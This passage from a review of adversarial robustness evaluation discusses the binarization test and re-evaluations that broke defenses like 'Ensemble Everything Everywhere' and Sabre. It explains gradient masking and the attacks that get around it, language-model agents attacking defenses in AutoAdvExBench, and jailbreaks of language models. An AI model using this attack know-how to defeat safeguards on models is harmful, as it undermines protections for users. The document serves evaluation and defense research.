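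Independent evidence supports that explanation for Mustafa and co-authors' defense. The improved attack came from the AutoAttack collection and was evidently AutoPGD. In the hardness experiment, FAB broke the defense more thoroughly and kept a perfect test score. So a better attack existed, and the test could distinguish it from the improved one.

The evidence is weaker for mixup inference, the defense by Pang and co-authors that averages over mixtures of images. Tramèr and colleagues had lowered its robust accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower it further, but didn't try because the defense is slow to run. The underlying adversarially trained network has 42.5% robust accuracy without the defense, so the attack had already removed almost all of the claimed benefit. Mixup inference also picks its images at random, which can lower the score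 of even a good attack.

For the last two defenses, the explanation rests mainly on the test itself. Only Zhang and Xu's defense was tested with ten boundary samples per image, which should have made the planted examples easier to find, but the improved attack, again from AutoAttack, still failed. Zimmermann and colleagues call the attack "likely" not optimal because nobody had adapted it to the defense. They take the imperfect score for Shan and co-authors' detector as a hint that an even stronger attack exists. The score could also mean that the test was too hard for that feature extractor, a possibility the paper raises in its discussion of hardness. Only a stronger attack that finds more adversarial examples in the original defense could settle which explanation is right.

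The adversarial examples found against the four defenses still count against them, regardless of how the attacks that found them score on the binarization test. But an attack can fail the test and still give an estimate close to the true robust accuracy, so a failure alone doesn't show that the estimate is far off.

### What the sample can measure

All thirteen defenses were breakable, and their original evaluations all overestimated robustness. The test caught 11 of these 13 weak evaluations, a detection rate of 85%. If the thirteen were a random sample of weak evaluations, a standard 95% confidence interval for this rate would be about 55% to 98%.

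The thirteen defenses were not a random sample. Zimmermann and colleagues do not say how they chose them, and they knew beforehand that the evaluations of nine of the eleven flagged defenses were faulty. Three of the four researchers had also co-written the 2020 study that broke six of the thirteen. They adjusted the number of samples for two defenses, but to keep random guessing from succeeding, not to make the original attacks fail. Their familiarity with the cases does not invalidate the scores, which anyone can recompute from the released code, but it makes the 85% detection rate a doubtful guide to how the test would do on new defenses with unfamiliar faults.

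Zimmermann et al. report the scores without error bars because they consider the sample large enough to keep results from varying much between runs. With 512 images, the standard error of a score near 0.95 is about one percentage point, which could change the result for a defense close to the pass mark but not for one scoring 0.04 or 0.26. Repeating the test would also mean drawing new boundary samples, training new readouts and starting PGD from different points, and the paper does not report how much the scores change as a result.

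The larger gap is that the audit doesn't show how often the test would falsely reject the attack used on a robust, well-evaluated defense, because the sample contains no such defense. The improved attacks are the nearest substitute, and four of the thirteen failed the test. The false alarm rate among the improved attacks would be 31% if all four were adequate, and zero if the paper's explanation is right in every case.

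Robust networks could make the problem worse. Their features tend to change little when an image changes slightly, so the planted example may be harder to reach than in the fragile networks that make up most of the sample. A simple control would have been to run a well-tuned PGD attack on an adversarially trained network whose robustness had held up under years of attacks. Several such networks were publicly available in 2022, but the audit did not include one.

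## Use of the test and later robustness evaluations, 2022 to 2026

Zimmermann and colleagues hoped that active tests would become a standard part of robustness evaluations. Their project page lists two workshops that accepted the paper in April 2022, one of them for an oral presentation, and NeurIPS accepted it in September. However, there is little sign that researchers who propose defenses have run the test on their own evaluations. The clearest later use was by a team that broke another group's defense and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped devise the test.

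Several recent papers still rely on older tools. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) responds to the 2019 evaluation guidelines by running AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench. AutoAttack meets some of the guidelines, such as using diverse attacks, but it doesn't meet the guideline to use adaptive attacks, because its set of attacks is fixed.

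*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) and *MPD-SGR* (2025) check their defenses for the five warning signs of gradient masking from 2018. Masking is a concern for spiking neural networks because their units send discrete pulses, which have no useful derivative, so an attacker has to use approximate gradients. Both papers report that their defenses show none of the signs, but both weaken one of the checks. In the original list, it was a warning sign if random sampling found adversarial examples that a gradient attack had missed. The two papers treat this check as passed because gradient attacks find some adversarial examples, but an attack could do that and still miss most of them.

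### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". It copies the input image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and passes the whole stack through one network. Linear readouts at several layers each produce a set of class scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines them in three steps:

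1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The defense was attractive because it needed no adversarial training and classified more than 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Its gradients also looked meaningful. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat", with no limit on the perturbation, produced an image with cat-like features. Robust networks often have such gradients, so the result suggested that gradient attacks worked properly on the defense.

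In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defense with its released code and applied the binarization test to its original evaluation. That evaluation's attack scored 60%, below the pass mark of 95%. The defense's randomness could have caused some of the shortfall, but stronger attacks confirmed that the original evaluation was weak.

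| Attack (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with another loss function and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and an adapted AutoPGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

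The figures are averages of ten runs on 100 test images. The sampling error is three to five percentage points, far too small to explain drops of 51 and 34 points from the AutoAttack results.

Zhang and colleagues traced the gradient masking to two sources, one of which was the randomness. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. This supports the advice in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) to also evaluate a deterministic version of any randomized defense. Even ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack here, probably because its 500 steps helped offset the noise.

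The other source was CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, computed adversarial examples for that version, and transferred them to the full defense, where accuracy fell by more than a third. This is probably because each class's output in CrossMax depends on the scores of at most two layers at a time, so no gradient flows through the other layers' scores, and the gradient changes abruptly when the layers' ranking changes.

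The researchers could not identify either source from the binarization score and needed the loss plots and the experiments with CrossMax to find them. The meaningful-looking gradients had been misleading, because a network with little robustness can also have them.

The first version of this re-evaluation, by four of the seven researchers, had a serious bug. Their attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit ε from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The perturbations were therefore ten times larger than the defense's threat model allowed, or nearly a third of the full brightness range. Fort, who co-authored the defense, found the bug. The 2025 revision fixed it and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The figures in the table come from that revision.

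The binarization test is unsuited to detecting such a bug because it exposes attacks that find too few adversarial examples, whereas this attack counted invalid images. An attack that used ten times the permitted range would probably score very well if the evaluator relied on the attack's own record of successes. Counting invalid examples also undermines the usual reading of robust accuracy as an upper bound, which assumes that every adversarial example lies within the limit. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final images to disk and using a separate script to check them against the original data and defense.

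### Other weak evaluations

Some evaluations also still used attacks that missed adversarial examples. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how single-line code changes broke Sabre, a defense published at a leading security conference that year. The first change removed an unnecessary BPDA substitute gradient from the evaluation. A later change added a substitute gradient for the step where Sabre rounds pixel values, which did require one. With this fix and pixels rounded to eleven levels, the attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Sabre normally reduces each pixel to black or white. With that setting, the attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with 13% in earlier work that used the black-and-white step alone, so the rest of Sabre had made the classifier less robust.

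Gradient masking can also arise without rounding or any other operation that lacks a derivative. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, using adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard network (ResNet-18) kept 88% accuracy under PGD with the front end, compared with 0% without it, even though the front end hardly changes the image and so should make little difference to the classifier's vulnerability. When the attack left the front end out of the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 0%.

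AutoAttack's gradient-free component, the Square Attack, still reduced this model's accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then built an ensemble of three such models and chose one at random for each run. This defeated the Square Attack too, especially when the underlying classifiers had received light adversarial training. A single model of that kind kept 92.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and 41.0% once the Square Attack was added. The ensemble kept 92.4% and 90.8%. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 71.1% at the time. An attack that bypassed the front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

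The random choice had therefore almost removed a classic sign of gradient masking, namely that an attack without gradients beats attacks that use them. When researchers run AutoAttack on a randomized model, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss, and recommends a special version that contains only gradient attacks.

Boytsov and colleagues diagnosed the gradient masking without the binarization test, but the test should be able to detect it, at least in the single model. The front end would become part of the feature extractor, so the modified classifier would also have masked gradients, and PGD would probably fail to find the planted adversarial example.

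Even a good attack can perform badly because of the software library it comes from. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes results from AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. AttackBench limits every attack to the same number of computations and records how far the attack reduces accuracy at each value of ε. The lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each ε forms a reference curve, and an attack's "optimality" measures how close it comes to that curve. On CIFAR-10, AutoPGD reached 90.9% optimality in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

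AttackBench can help researchers decide which attack and implementation to use. But its reference curve is only as good as the best attack in the collection, so optimality scores would remain high if all 102 attacks missed the same adversarial examples. The binarization test has a more reliable reference, because at least one adversarial example is known to exist. It also checks the attack on the defense being evaluated, where an attack with a high average rank may still fail.

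### Automated re-evaluation

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do some of the expert work that breaking a defense usually takes. It used 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified versions written for a self-study course. Each model worked as an agent that could read files, run code and revise its attack. It had to return versions of 1,000 images altered within a fixed limit, and it succeeded if the defense's accuracy on them was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

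Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. Its results on the 51 real implementations show where it got stuck:

- It got 31 of them to run in the required form.
- It obtained a gradient for 22.
- It carried out a successful one-step attack on 13.
- It completed a PGD attack on 11.

When masked gradients pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a fix. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow. Old code is an obstacle for people too, and Carlini and colleagues, who spent a few hours on each of 211 defense papers with public code, got the code working for only 46.

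These scores come from models available in early 2025. *Claudini* (2026) reports that language-model agents have since designed attacks on other language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods. Breaking an image defense is a different task, but given this result, 21% is a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026.

The binarization test is unnecessary when an agent breaks a defense. If the agent fails, evaluators could use the test to check its attack as they would any other. The agent could also use the test for feedback while improving its attack.

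### Language models

Much of the research on adversarial inputs has moved from images to language models. A central problem there is the *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model produce harmful output despite its safety training. Rando and co-authors argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025, published in 2026) that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones. They point out that progress was slow even on small image perturbations, a much simpler problem, and fear that another decade of work may achieve little.

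Schwinn and co-authors expect outside re-evaluations to become rarer in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). If so, readers will depend more on defense authors' own evaluations, and a test that those authors can run themselves would become more valuable. Nasr and co-authors (2025) used adaptive attacks to overcome twelve defenses, most of which had near-zero reported attack success. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites this work as evidence that fixed defenses remain brittle.

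Zimmermann and colleagues wrote only about image classifiers, so any claim about how their test would work on text is an inference. The test requires a limit on the perturbation, a readout that the evaluator can replace, and a clear criterion of success, and language models have none of these in their usual form.

In the test, the evaluator plants an adversarial example inside the ε-ball, but text has no natural equivalent of ε. A jailbreak may share no words with the plain request it replaces. An evaluator could impose a limit, such as a maximum number of added words, and plant an example within it. A pass would then apply only to attackers who keep to that limit, and real attackers have no reason to do so.

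Replacing the readout of a language model is also difficult. An image classifier makes one decision from one set of features, so attacking a new two-class readout is much the same task as attacking the original. A language model's last layer chooses one word or word fragment at a time, whereas harmfulness is a property of the whole answer. With a two-class readout the model would no longer write text, so an attack designed to elicit particular text would have no target. The test would be easier to adapt to *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect misuse. An evaluator could retrain a probe in much the same way as an image classifier's readout, although the input would still have no natural limit.

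For images, the evaluator can check success by comparing two class labels and measuring a distance. For a language model, a person or another model must judge whether an answer is harmful, and a judge that is too quick to call answers harmful would count failed attacks as successes. The evaluator could avoid this judgment by training the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to a secret phrase, then testing whether the attack can find the phrase. But even an excellent attack could fail this test, because there may be no sign that the search is getting closer, so a low score would not be evidence of a weak attack. An attack on an image classifier can work toward the planted example because the readout's score usually changes gradually as the pixels change.
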